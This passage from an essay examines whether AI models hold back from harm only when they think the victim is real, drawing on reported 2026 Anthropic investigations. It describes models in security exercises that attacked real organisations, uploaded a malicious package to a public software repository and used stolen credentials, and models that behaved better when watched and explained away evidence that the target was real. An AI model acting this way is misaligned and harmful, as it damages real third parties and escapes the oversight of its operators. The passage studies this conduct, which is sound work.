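A model that does something violent in what it takes to be a simulation may therefore still have a restraint that depends on the victim being real. Most people would happily shoot a character in a video game. People show some distress even at pretend harm, as the experiments with rubber knives found, but they nearly always go through with it. To find out whether an agent would show restraint without sanctions, researchers would need it to believe that the victim was real and nobody was watching.

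One of the 2025 experiments came a little closer to separating the two. Anthropic told Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test. If concern for a victim were restraining it, we would expect the opposite, since a test has nobody to hurt. The result fits a system that has learned to behave well when people are checking. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs to the model, so something else about a particular run could have affected both what it said and what it did.

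### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026 several models harmed real organisations after being told they were in a simulation. They were doing security exercises where they had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They were also told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of these cases in July, and the company found a fourth in August.

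In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew this explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably security companies' scanners, and the model used access details from one of them to get into a company's live database. At one point, it reasoned that uploading to the real repository would be an attack on the real world and not okay, but it then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

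To test how sincere this conclusion was, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real only three times, in about 1 per cent of its actions.

They also replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, this raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. If the model had continued because it believed nobody would get hurt, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

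The model never uploaded the package by its original route after being told plainly that the system it was using was live and on the public internet, although in 22 per cent of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It also stopped in 90 per cent of replays when it was reminded, immediately before its next step, that only the systems named in the task were allowed, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder had come three steps earlier.

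The statement that the system was live removed any doubt that the model was acting on the real internet. This was usually enough to stop the model, even though the statement threatened no punishment. That counts against the claim that learned norms have no influence on an agent without human drives. If norms had no influence on the model, it is also hard to see why it would keep explaining away the evidence that it was breaking one. Bandura described people doing this when they disengage their conscience. But a language model has read many human excuses and may produce them without having any self-condemnation to avoid.

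Mythos 5's answers also seemed to depend on who would read them. When the researchers asked whether it might be causing real harm, it admitted the possibility 13 per cent of the time, but this rose to 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. Byrnes would expect this sort of pattern from a system that has learned how to look obedient. However, Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to hide what they had done, which he might not have expected.

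An unreleased research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a replica. It stopped its attack as soon as it realised the mistake, but it carried on in most replays, so stopping may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, because the company had the same name as the fictional one and the model assumed the attack was allowed. It was much less likely to go ahead when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Permission seems to have mattered more to Opus 4.7 than whether the target was real, much as it mattered to the people who accepted the harsh treatment of military trainees when the Pentagon allowed it.

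Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. This time the testers had connected it deliberately, so its internet access was not due to a configuration mistake.

Byrnes fears that reinforcement learning wears away the restraint that models get from imitating people. If it does, one might expect these excuses to become more common during that stage of training. Anthropic looked for such a trend and found some biased reasoning in the training records, but it didn't increase as training went on, and adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced it. This is mildly encouraging, though it concerns one kind of reasoning in one company's models, and the company was investigating itself. Anthropic has given METR, an independent research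 group, access to carry out its own investigation.

In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. That was true of the copy, where nobody could get hurt, so their results can't show how often either model would take such an action against a real person.
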